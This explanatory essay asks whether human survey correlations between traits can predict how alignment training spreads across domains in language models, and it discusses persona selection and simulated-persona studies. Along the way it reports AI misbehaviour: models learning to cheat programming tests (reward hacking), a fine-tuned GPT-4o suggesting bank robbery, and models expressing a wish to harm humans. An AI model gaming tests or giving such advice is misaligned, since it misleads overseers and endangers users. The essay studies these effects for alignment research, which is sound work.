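# Language models as populations of personas, and whether human between-person data can predict how their alignment generalizes

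## What is the argument that human group data apply to a language model?

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Developers train these models on a limited range of tasks and then release them into situations the training did not cover, so they need to predict how training in one area will change behavior in another. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming exercises with scoring that accidentally rewards cheating, and the model learns to write code that passes the tests without doing the task. Will the model also lie to its users? If surveys show that people who cheat also tend to lie, does that help predict whether the model will?

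According to the population argument, a language model that has learned from millions of authors may hold something like a population of characters, and training may work by picking among them. If so, a survey that compares many people with one another would be the right kind of evidence for predicting the effects of training. Otherwise, it would seem to help very little, because the developer is changing a single model. The argument depends on a distinction that psychologists draw between two kinds of correlation.

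### Differences between people and changes within one person

A between-person correlation measures how strongly people who are higher than others on one trait tend to be higher on another. A within-person correlation measures how strongly changes in one trait go with changes in another in the same person. Both range from −1 to +1, and they can have opposite signs. For example, in an invented class of three students, each student leaves some homework undone every term. For each undone piece, the student either copies a classmate's work or makes up an excuse.

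| Student | Autumn | Spring | Summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 copied, 2 excuses | 1 copied, 1 excuse | 2 copied, 0 excuses | 1 copied, 1 excuse |
| Ben | 5 copied, 3 excuses | 3 copied, 5 excuses | 4 copied, 4 excuses | 4 copied, 4 excuses |
| Cara | 7 copied, 7 excuses | 8 copied, 6 excuses | 6 copied, 8 excuses | 7 copied, 7 excuses |

Across the students' averages, the between-person correlation between copying and lying is +1. Within each student it is −1, because each piece of homework a student copies leaves one fewer excuse to invent. A teacher deciding whose excuses to doubt should use the between-person correlation, but needs the within-person one to predict what will happen to Ana's excuses if she starts to copy more. The between-person correlation would wrongly predict that Ana will invent more excuses.

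Between-person and within-person correlations sometimes agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, since taller people are usually heavier and a child who grows taller also gains weight. The correlations tend to differ when two behaviours draw on the same resource, as when a student can either copy a piece of undone homework or make an excuse for it. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) describe a hypothetical diary study in which everyone feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious than people who drink less.

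Many surveys question each person only once, so the correlation they yield mixes between-person and within-person correlations. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* describes it as a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend on how much of the variance comes from stable differences between people. In the class, these differences account for nine tenths of the variance in both behaviours, so the correlation across all nine entries in the table is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A researcher who had only this figure could not tell that every student trades one behaviour off against the other.

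The distinction stops mattering when a process is ergodic, meaning that statistics across a population equal statistics over time within each member. The concept comes from thermodynamics, and the psychologist Peter Molenaar used it in 2004 to criticize his field's reliance on differences between people. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the two requirements for normally distributed processes. Each person's process must be stable over time, with a constant average and no cycles, and every person must obey exactly the same dynamic model. Learning and development almost always violate the first requirement because they involve growth or decline. Molenaar concludes that if either requirement fails, there is no lawful relation between what researchers find across people and what they would find by following one person.

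In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the gap between correlations across people and correlations within them. They calculated nine correlations both ways from six existing sets of repeated measurements, mostly of mood and symptoms. The averages agreed in four cases and disagreed in five. For instance, depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people and at 0.47 within them. The correlations also spread two to four times as widely between individuals as between group snapshots. Adolf and Fried reply, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, that inferences from group to individual can still hold once researchers account for how people differ or change. The objection still looks serious for a language model, because training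 is meant to change the model, which rules out stability, and nobody can assume that a model changes by the same rules as a person.

### How a language model acquires a character

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. A vast number of these adjustments produce a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text.

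This kind of prediction requires more than a knowledge of grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication. Similarly, continuing an argument on a web forum requires some model of the participants' goals, tempers and writing styles. They gave one of Anthropic's base models the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gave her a lukewarm reference. A persona here is a character that a language model can simulate, with traits, aims and a manner of speaking.

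Base models make awkward products because they will continue any document in any voice. Developers therefore turn them into assistants through post-training, either by training them on examples of good answers or by rewarding the good answers they produce. The Assistant is the persona that a chat model learns in post-training to present to users. Anyone with access to the model can train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which is called fine-tuning.

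A model is aligned, roughly, if it is honest, avoids harm and stays open to human correction. Its alignment generalizes if training for good conduct in some settings improves its conduct in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained two models identically for 95 percent of the computation. For the remaining 5 percent, one model continued with ordinary training data while the other practised conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and significantly worse on one. On a test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the other model scored 0.136.

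Bad conduct also spreads across domains. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. This is an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persona generalization" for the wider pattern, in which fine-tuning in one domain changes behaviour in others. In that study, models trained to give unsafe medical advice also gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself repairs.

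For models, as for people, comparing individuals is different from changing one. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared a range of OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, at about 0.11 on average. That figure describes differences between models. The health experiment changed how one model was trained, and most of its scores rose together. Training can therefore affect many scores at once even if those scores are weakly correlated across finished models. Neither result shows whether correlations among people could have predicted the effect.

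### Three premises and a conclusion

The population argument can now be put exactly.

1. A language model simulates many personas.
2. Traits vary together across those personas as they do across people.
3. Training moves the model by selecting among personas, so that some become more probable and others less.

Therefore, between-person correlations predict which traits spread when training strengthens one of them.

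If a program wrote as one of the students in the class, Ana, Ben or Cara, with equal probability, it would on average copy four pieces of homework a term and make up four excuses. Training that rewards copying might shift the probabilities to one sixth for Ana, one third for Ben and one half for Cara. Average copying and average excuses would then both rise to five, although no student had changed. Training might instead leave the probabilities alone and push each student to copy one more piece. Average copying would again rise to five, but average excuses would fall to three. The two kinds of training have opposite effects on lying, but a developer who measured only copying could not tell them apart.

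The calculation extends to any number of personas. If training selects personas only by how much they cheat, and average lying rises in a straight line with cheating across personas, then

change in lying = slope × change in cheating.

The slope is the correlation between lying and cheating across personas, multiplied by the standard deviation of lying (a measure of how widely personas differ in it) and divided by the standard deviation of cheating. In the class it equals 1. Molenaar's objection does not apply because the formula uses no within-person correlation. The argument does not require any single persona to change, so it does not matter whether personas change in the way that populations vary.

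Several researchers come close to making this argument. Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give the response in a training example, and then expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. In one of their cases, a model learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm humans. In another, a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They explain both cases by saying that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This is a between-person claim, and it combines the ideas of many personas and of selection.

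OpenAI had suggested a similar rule of thumb eight months earlier, which was to imagine the kind of person who would excel at the training task and then consider how that person might behave elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise read the earlier experiments as evidence that narrow training in bad conduct selects harmful personas.

The argument needs the premise that traits vary together in the model as they do in people. Without it, a rule of thumb about what sort of person writes insecure code doesn't justify applying a psychologist's table of correlations to the model. The training text gives a reason to take this premise seriously. An author's traits leave traces in the same document, and a model predicts the rest of the document better if it learns which traces go together. A malicious programmer may be malicious in other ways, and learning this helps the model predict text whether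 or not anyone wants it to make the connection.

### What fails without each premise

Without many personas, training has nothing to select from. It can only alter a single individual, and human group data are as doubtful a guide to that individual as they are to Ana. The personas must also still be present when the training in question takes place, so a base model with thousands of them would give the argument little support if post-training had already reduced them to one.

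A model might hold a large population of personas in which traits combine differently than they do in people. Base models learn from novels and stories about robots as well as letters and forum posts. If ruthless characters in fiction were unusually truthful, selecting for ruthlessness could make a model more honest. Traits would still spread from one area to another and the formula would still hold, but human surveys would not provide the right slope, so developers would have to measure the correlations inside the model itself.

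The human correlations can also mislead in a subtler way. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, stress that a given person's behaviour varies more across situations than people vary from one another. They cite a collection of Reddit posts in which between 72 and 74 percent of the variance in trait-related behaviour lay within persons, measurement noise included. A base model is usually trained on an author's writing from one situation at a time, so the correlations it learns may resemble the mixture from a one-off survey more than a pure between-person correlation. With 73 percent of the variance within students, the mixture in the class would be 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−1), or −0.46, and copying would appear to go with fewer lies. The class is an extreme case, and where the between-person and within-person correlations have the same sign, the mixture has that sign too. Still, "as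 they do across people" needs to be defined as either across people averaged over situations or across particular people in particular situations.

Selection could fail even if the other two premises were true. Training might add a habit, such as writing code that recognizes the test, to whatever persona is already in place. Or it might push every persona a little in the same direction, like the teacher who gets each student to copy one more piece, in which case the effect within each persona is what matters. An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that how a model learns matters. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and the researchers confined training on unsafe medical advice to either the first three layers or the last three. They fitted a line relating the rate of unsafe answers about medicine to the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs, after a standard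 statistical transformation of both rates. The slope was 0.63 for the early layers and 0.37 for the late ones.

Both cases used the same kind of training data and had the same kind of personas available before training, so a forecast from trait correlations alone would have given the same slope for both. A defender of the argument could answer that training the late layers mostly teaches a model what to say on the trained topic and does less to change which persona is speaking. This may well be right, but it would make selection a matter of degree, so a forecast from human data would also need an estimate of how much of a given round of training is selection.

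## What is a language model a population of?

The population argument assumes that a language model simulates many personas. One reason to believe this is that models are trained to predict the next words in a text, and they do this better when they can infer what sort of person is writing.

### Why prediction involves guessing the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists ten statements chosen at random from those he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict the next statement in an article, without giving it the authors' types.

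The network could predict an article's statements better by guessing the author's type. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. Before an article begins, its first statement is equally likely to come from either set. Now suppose that the first five statements all come from set A. An A-type author was certain to produce this pattern, an O-type author had a 1 in 32 chance, and a B-type author could not have produced it. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is A-type, and the probability that the sixth statement also comes from set A is 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2, or about 0.985.

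The network learned to make this inference. A simple statistical readout of its internal state at the fifth statement identified the type of author in 98 percent of new articles. Under the same assumptions, no method could do much better, because about 2 percent of articles come from O-type authors whose first five statements happen to come from one set. When Andreas fixed the network's internal state at its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time. The network as a whole had beliefs only in the sense that it could write as an author who had them.

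Networks trained on real text also learn facts about authors. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

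Authors also differ in style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors, and each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Current models can often name the author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a *New Yorker* short story to Joyce Carol Oates, citing its combination of syntax and subject matter. In a test on scientific papers, models named an author of 12 percent of the papers from topic keywords, 53 percent from the title and abstract, and 76 percent from the full text. The models were clearly doing more than guessing who works on a topic, but style may not account for all of the improvement, because a full text also contains more detail about the subject.

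### From simulators to the persona selection model

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) introduced the best-known vocabulary for this way of thinking. It calls the trained model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, so the results reflect differences between the students. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may reflect the character that the prompt called up, and a different prompt may produce a character who knows the answer. janus also argues that a model trained only to predict can simulate characters with any goals, including goals that conflict with one another.

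A few lines of text usually fit many possible characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, therefore describe a chatbot as maintaining a distribution of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. A person would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible until the end. If the player asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. (A chatbot that wrote its choice in hidden notes at the start would avoid this.)

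On this view, the population is a set of probabilities over personas, not a collection of stored individuals. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents separate characters internally. The probabilities depend on the text so far, so a prompt that opens a medical consultation gives a different population from one that opens a pirate story. Any claim about how traits correlate across a model's personas therefore has to specify the prompts.

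Marks and colleagues credit these earlier writers and condense the idea into two claims, which they call the persona selection model. The first is that base models learn to simulate diverse personas based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in the training data. The second is that post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, which users then mainly interact with. They leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

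### Signs of personas inside the models

A model might write convincingly as many people without organizing its internal processing around characters. Researchers can partly check this by examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A direction in the space of possible activations can correspond to a trait or a role.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight chat models play 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. Each role answered the same 240 questions, including how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which a model had taken on the role, then found the directions in which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation. The direction of greatest variation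 was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from roles such as ghost and bard to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and each model's ordinary Assistant voice lay almost at the consultant end. The Assistant axis is a closely related direction that runs from the average role to the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues checked base models to see whether post-training had created this arrangement. They ran answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through its base version and found nearly identical main directions. They also added the Assistant axis to the activations of two base models as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious or spiritual callings. Base models have not yet been trained to play the Assistant, so the axis seems to have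 started as a direction for helpful humans and become associated with AI later.

The Assistant also shares smaller components with characters in text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues split a model's activations into separate features, each active on a particular kind of content. Some features were active on passages in which people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When the researchers strengthened one of these features, the Assistant behaved in the same way. Features for chatbots such as Alexa, and for computer-controlled video game characters, were also often active while the Assistant was talking. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would tend to overestimate how much the Assistant inherits.

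These results are good evidence that base models distinguish many characters and that the Assistant is built from the same material. They are much weaker evidence about how common each character is. The researchers made the list of 275 roles with the help of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the spread among the roles partly reflects that list. The base version of Gemma was also given answers that the chat model had written, which shows that it can tell the characters apart but not how often it would produce each one. The population argument needs these frequencies, because a correlation between two traits depends on how often each combination occurs. Some of the characters, such as hives and swarms, are also not human, and psychologists have no survey data on them. In two of the three models, these characters were at one end of the second most important direction, with teenagers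 and procrastinators at the other.

### One document usually shows one person in one situation

Even for the human part of the population, it is not obvious what counts as one member. It could be a person averaged over all the situations of their life, a fictional character, or a person-in-context, meaning a particular person in a particular situation. Harry and Feng give the example of a resident who ignores a flood warning from the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks on the door. The profile "distrusts authorities" fits the resident's response to the warning but would mislead a rescue planner about their response to the neighbour.

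Most training documents show persons-in-context. As Andreas points out, people write web text at a particular moment, in a particular mental state and with a particular goal. A complaint to an airline shows a furious customer, but not the same woman calming a nervous colleague the next morning. If she also wrote to the colleague, nothing would normally link the two texts. Such documents can therefore teach a base model only which traits appear together in one person at one time. In *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), Africa and Irving of the research organization Resolution similarly trace the coupling of behaviours in language models to text from many pairs of person and context.

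The law of total covariance shows what a model would learn from such documents. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, before scaling to the range from −1 to +1 that turns it into a correlation. For two traits X and Y,

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | person], E[Y | person]) + E[Cov(X, Y | person)].

E[X | person] is a person's average level of X over all situations. The first term on the right is therefore the covariance between people's averages, and the second is the covariance within each person, averaged over people. If the same share *b* of the variance lies between persons for both traits, dividing by the standard deviations gives the same weighted sum as in a survey that questions each person once:

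pooled correlation = *b* × between-person correlation + (1 − *b*) × within-person correlation.

Suppose blunt people lie more than others, with a between-person correlation of +0.5, but each person lies slightly less when being blunt, because being blunt often means saying what one thinks. Suppose this within-person correlation is −0.2. If 20 percent of the variance lies between persons, the pooled correlation is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.06. A model that saw each person once would learn that bluntness is a weak sign of honesty, while a psychologist who compared people's averages would report that it was a fairly strong sign of dishonesty.

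| Share of variance between persons | Pooled correlation of bluntness and lying |
|---|---|
| 2% | −0.19 |
| 20% | −0.06 |
| 27% | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.15 |
| 90% | +0.43 |

The sign changes when the between-person share passes 29 percent. Changes in a person's behaviour can therefore outweigh a large difference between people without correlating strongly, as long as they make up most of the variance.

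Training text from the web also represents people in proportion to how much they write, whereas a survey normally includes each respondent once. Andreas notes that automated processes produced some of the text. The correlations in the text could therefore differ from those in a representative sample of adults, even without any variation between situations.

### How much of the variance lies between persons?

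Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure this share in ordinary online writing. They collected 5,001 Reddit posts, three by each of 1,667 users, with each user's posts coming from three different forums. Two software tools extracted psychological features from every post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then used these features to fill in personality questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave each post scores on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. In this collection, 72 to 74 percent of the variance appeared to lie within persons and 26 to 28 percent between them.

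Harry and Feng analysed the same posts later in the year and estimated the between-person share at only about 1 to 2 percent, with an average of 1.3 percent for the five main personality traits. Their estimate differs from the earlier one mainly because they corrected for the small number of posts per user.

If users did not differ and posts varied around a common average with a variance of 1, the average of any three posts would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1/3. A researcher who mistook this variation for a real difference between users would calculate a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent. The earlier study's 26 percent is barely higher. By the same arithmetic, it corresponds to a true share of about 2 percent, which agrees with the corrected estimate. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their between-person figure and describe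 26 percent as a likely upper bound.

The floor also weakens two of Harry and colleagues' supporting arguments. They say that the share was nearly the same on all 26 scales, and that noise alone would have made it vary more. But if users hardly differed on any scale, every share would be close to 25 percent. They also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7 percent of users had posts of at least two types, but random sorting into six equally common types would have given 97.2 percent.

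The within-person share includes measurement noise, so it doesn't show that 98 percent of human character depends on the situation. The measurements are noisy. The two tools' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Their agreement on the shape of a post's whole profile across the 26 scales was much higher, at 0.71, but it would also be high if both tools gave every post the same typical profile. The scores do contain some information about the situation. With both tools, for example, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general discussion forum.

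Noise can change the sign of the pooled correlation. Independent errors in measuring two traits add to the variance within persons but not to the covariance. Suppose that in the example of bluntness and lying, 20 percent of the variance lies between persons, 30 percent comes from real changes within them and 50 percent is noise. The pooled correlation is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = +0.04, so the psychologist's table at least gives the right sign. A language model is trained on posts, not questionnaire scores, so what it learns depends on the ratio of stable differences between persons to real changes within them. The Reddit studies do not establish that ratio. Studies that record people's behaviour repeatedly in daily life provide better evidence that the changes are large. Harry and Feng cite Fleeson and Gallagher's 2009 analysis of fifteen such studies for the finding that most variation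 in trait-related behaviour is within persons.

A model can often infer the author's situation from the text. It can then compare different people in the same situation, which removes the situation's shared effects and might raise the between-person share. In the Reddit data, Harry and colleagues subtracted each forum's average from the scores of its posts, and their uncorrected share went from 27.3 to 26.6 percent. The forum is a crude measure of the situation, however, because nearly a third of the posts came from AskReddit, where people discuss almost anything.

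### Simulated people vary too little

Researchers who study model personas often give a chat model a written profile and ask it to respond as that person. This produces a very different population from the one in the training text. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate all 1,667 Reddit users from profiles based on their scores for values, motivation and risk. Differences between persons accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the variance in the simulated personality ratings. The profiles did not mention the forum, so little in them would make a simulated user change from one post to the next. Adding the forum's name to the prompt lowered the average share only from 91 to 80 percent.

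The comparison with real users is not quite fair, because the real scores came from a noisy analysis of posts and the simulated ones from the model's direct ratings. Less noise within each person raises the share of variance that lies between people. Even so, a correlation across prompted personas probably gives much more weight to stable differences between people than the training text does. A researcher could find that prompted personas closely match human surveys and still not know which correlations the base model uses when it continues a document.

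Harry and Feng also prove a limit on what any fixed profile can reproduce. They start with a person's behaviour in one situation, subtract the person's average and the situation's average, and add back the overall average. The remainder reflects how that person responds to that particular situation. Part of it is typical of people of the same type, as when sceptics in general respond badly to an official notice. The rest, which they call Δ, is peculiar to the individual. According to their theorem, the remainders in a simulation have zero covariance with Δ, however detailed the profile or large the model.

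The theorem's two main assumptions are that, among people of the same type and demographic group, the profile contains no information about Δ and neither do the situations in which people appear. The proof also requires that the profile and the situation are independent among people with the same type, group and Δ, that people are sampled independently, and that the randomness in the model's output is unrelated to everything else. It then applies the law of total covariance, with types of people in place of individuals. Within a type, the covariance is zero because the simulation depends only on the profile, the situation and random noise, none of which contains information about Δ. Between types, it is zero because Δ averages zero in every type by definition.

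The assumption about the profile already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that a more capable model cannot make up for the missing information. Harry and Feng extend the result to profiles that leak a little information about Δ, but their bound is loose. If no remainder can exceed one point on the rating scale, the bound allows a covariance of 0.4, out of a possible 1, when the total leak is 0.02 nats, which is very little information. They acknowledge that the assumption also fails if the profile draws on the person's own behaviour in many situations.

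### Authors and characters who appear more than once

A lot of training text follows one person through many situations. Shanahan and colleagues list novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts among the sources of a model's characters. A biography may show its subject bullying a subordinate, flattering a rival and comforting a child. Famous or prolific authors also recur across documents, often under their own names. Marks and colleagues observe that a language model has to model Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. It can draw on decades of his speeches, interviews and memoirs to do this.

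Work on identifying authors suggests that models can connect such documents even without a name. *Frontier models need only one text* shows this for scientists and at least one novelist. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) observes that an author may have several substyles, depending on context. A method that attributes a new document to the author of the most similar existing one can then choose the wrong person. Modelling each author as a mixture of substyles improved attribution with all four systems in the study. So people's writing changes with the situation, but enough stays the same for a model to recognize them.

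This is only a partial answer to the argument about persons-in-context. A recognizable prose style does not show that an author's honesty or kindness is equally stable. People with biographies are also unlike most people who post on forums, and characters in novels combine traits in ways that their authors find believable. But text that follows people across situations can have more influence than its volume suggests, because it contains information that isolated documents lack.

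In the example of bluntness and lying, suppose a model compares a character's bluntness in one chapter with the same character's lying in another. If the passing influences in the two chapters are unrelated, only the stable differences between people contribute to the covariance. The correlation is then 0.2 × 0.5, or +0.10, compared with −0.06 within a single scene. A good predictor would learn both correlations, so after a character is blunt, it would assign a slightly lower probability to a lie in the same scene and a slightly higher one to a lie in a later chapter.

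Forecasts about alignment are mostly like the comparison between chapters. The developer who accidentally rewarded cheating on programming exercises wants to know whether the model will lie in unrelated conversations. If the model keeps the same persona in both situations, between-person correlations may therefore matter more for these forecasts than their small share of the variance suggests.

How much they matter depends on how varied the evidence is. In the example, one observation of bluntness one standard deviation above average raises the expected level of lying in a new situation by 0.10 standard deviations. If bluntness averages that high over twenty unrelated situations, the expected level rises by 0.42, close to the 0.5 we would predict from a survey of people's averages. A thousand programming exercises might count as a thousand situations or closer to one. If they all bring out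 the same side of a person, the estimate stays near 0.10 however many exercises the developer adds.

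## Do traits vary together across simulated personas as they do across people?

A developer can only use human surveys to predict which traits selection will spread if a model's personas combine traits the way people do. To test this, researchers have one model answer questionnaires as hundreds of different people and then correlate the answers, as a psychologist would with real respondents.

### Comparing simulated people with real ones

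*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used ten questionnaires that 816 people in China had filled in. One measured the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The other nine covered subjects such as stress, coping, anxiety and resilience. For each person, the researchers put the 20 Big Five answers into a prompt, in lines such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree", and told the model to role-play that person and answer the other nine questionnaires.

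This produces a simulated score for every real one. The researchers then calculate the correlation between each pair of traits, once in the human data and once in the simulated data. Plotting each simulated correlation against the human correlation for the same pair gives a cloud of points, to which they fit a straight line:

simulated correlation = intercept + slope × human correlation.

Alignment is the correlation between the two sets of correlations. It measures how well the model reproduces which pairs of traits are strongly related, weakly related or opposed. The slope measures how strong the simulated correlations are overall relative to those in people, and a slope above 1 is called amplification. If three pairs of traits correlate at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in people and at 0.14, 0.42 and 0.70 in the simulation, the alignment is a perfect 1 but the slope is 1.4.

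Amplification makes forecasts based on human data too small. If two traits correlate at 0.3 in people, someone two standard deviations above average on the first will on average be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second. With a slope of 1.4, the correlation across the model's personas is 0.42, and the expected level on the second trait rises to 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 standard deviations. A developer who relied on the human survey would predict the right direction but underestimate the spillover across personas by 29 percent.

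### Early attempts with GPT-4

The first results were discouraging. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two kinds of persona. The 150 generic personas each consisted of four or five random sentences about a person, while the 1,000 demographic personas listed the age, sex, job, income and similar details of real people in a British survey. The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to check whether questionnaire items grouped into the traits they were supposed to measure.

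GPT-4 with generic personas came closest to the human result. In its answers, items were tied to their traits about as strongly as in human data, except that nearly all the neuroticism items had weak ties. Even so, the Big Five correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people. With demographic personas, the analysis of GPT-4's answers failed, probably because the traits were too highly correlated to tell apart. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the generic descriptions worked better because they mentioned what people habitually do and feel, whereas demographic details are only weakly related to personality.

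Models have improved since then, and so have the personas. Researchers now often give the model a real person's own answers or an interview transcript. They also compare the whole pattern of correlations between different questionnaires, which is a more direct test of the population argument than whether the items form five groups. (Factor analyses that compare different models with one another, and not the personas of a single model, address a separate question.)

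### Eight hundred people and nine questionnaires

With these richer personas, Liu and colleagues found very high alignment. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, alignment was about 0.96, meaning that the human correlations accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the simulated ones, and the slope was 1.42. All 12 model versions they tested had slopes above 1, and the slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 1.62 in one analysis.

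The researchers ruled out several trivial explanations. Similar wording between items was not enough to explain the result, because a program that predicted answers from similarity of meaning had a slope of 0.99 and accounted for only 52 percent of the variance. Changing the order of the Big Five items or asking one question at a time made almost no difference. The result also held for the nine predicted questionnaires alone, without the Big Five answers that the researchers had supplied. Gemini's slope in that analysis was 1.41.

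Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They typically turned the 20 answers into a short character sketch, for example of someone pessimistic and prone to worry, and then used the sketch to work out their own answers. When the researchers gave Gemini only the sketch, its slope fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.33. With both the sketch and the original 20 answers, the slope was 1.44. The sketch alone was therefore enough to produce most of the correlations, including the amplification.

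A model can reproduce correlations across people without accurately predicting each person's scores. The correlation between a simulated person's scores and the real person's scores averaged only 0.37 for Gemini and 0.44 for Claude. Models that amplified more also predicted individuals better, so amplification is not simply an error that better models avoid.

### Small models, large models and base models

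Liu and colleagues tested only large chat models. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared models of different sizes, before and after post-training. The study used 14 models from two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half were base models and half were "instruct" models, which have had post-training.

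The human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. Each questionnaire's answers served in turn as the persona. For instance, the model received a student's answers to the loneliness questionnaire and predicted the student's answers to the other six. The questionnaires contain 16 subscales (groups of items measuring one thing), which form 120 pairs.

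Alignment rose with model size, reaching 0.81 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model. The slope also rose, from 0.52 in the smallest Qwen instruct model to 0.85 in Llama 3B, 1.41 in Qwen 7B and 1.53 in Qwen 14B. Traits therefore looked less connected in small models than they are in people, and more connected in large ones.

The researchers also tested whether copying from the prompt or similar wording between items explained the match between simulated and human correlations. Simulated correlations were no closer to the human ones when both subscales came from the questionnaire in the prompt, and controlling for similarity between items barely changed the match. However, the two larger base models they compared in this way matched the human data less well than two random halves of the students matched each other.

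The researchers then examined the models' internal activations. They wrote prompts containing answers to all 114 items, with the answers for one subscale set to the maximum or minimum and the rest chosen at random. The model answered 20 open questions, such as how they spend a weekend, as the person described by those answers. The average difference in activations between the high and low versions gave a direction for that subscale. If lonely students are less satisfied with life, the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should be roughly opposite in a model organized like the human data. The last two columns of the table show how closely similarity between directions tracked the human correlations.

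| Model | Slope, base | Slope, instruct | Internal match, base | Internal match, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.00 | 1.35 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.28 | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

None of the seven base models scored above 0.14 on the internal measure, but the base version of Qwen 14B must have represented the relevant information somehow, because its answers followed the human pattern and amplified it. A statistical readout of the activations also recovered the correlations about as well from the base version as from the instruct version. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the population argument, which relies on what a model learned by predicting text.

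The difference may come partly from how the models were tested. A base model given an open question can easily drift out of character, which would blur the directions. Lu and colleagues gave a base model answers written by its chat version and found nearly identical role directions in both models. Hsu and colleagues' result may therefore show only that post-training makes a model stay in character more consistently, not that it creates the relations between traits.

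### Does amplification come from removing noise?

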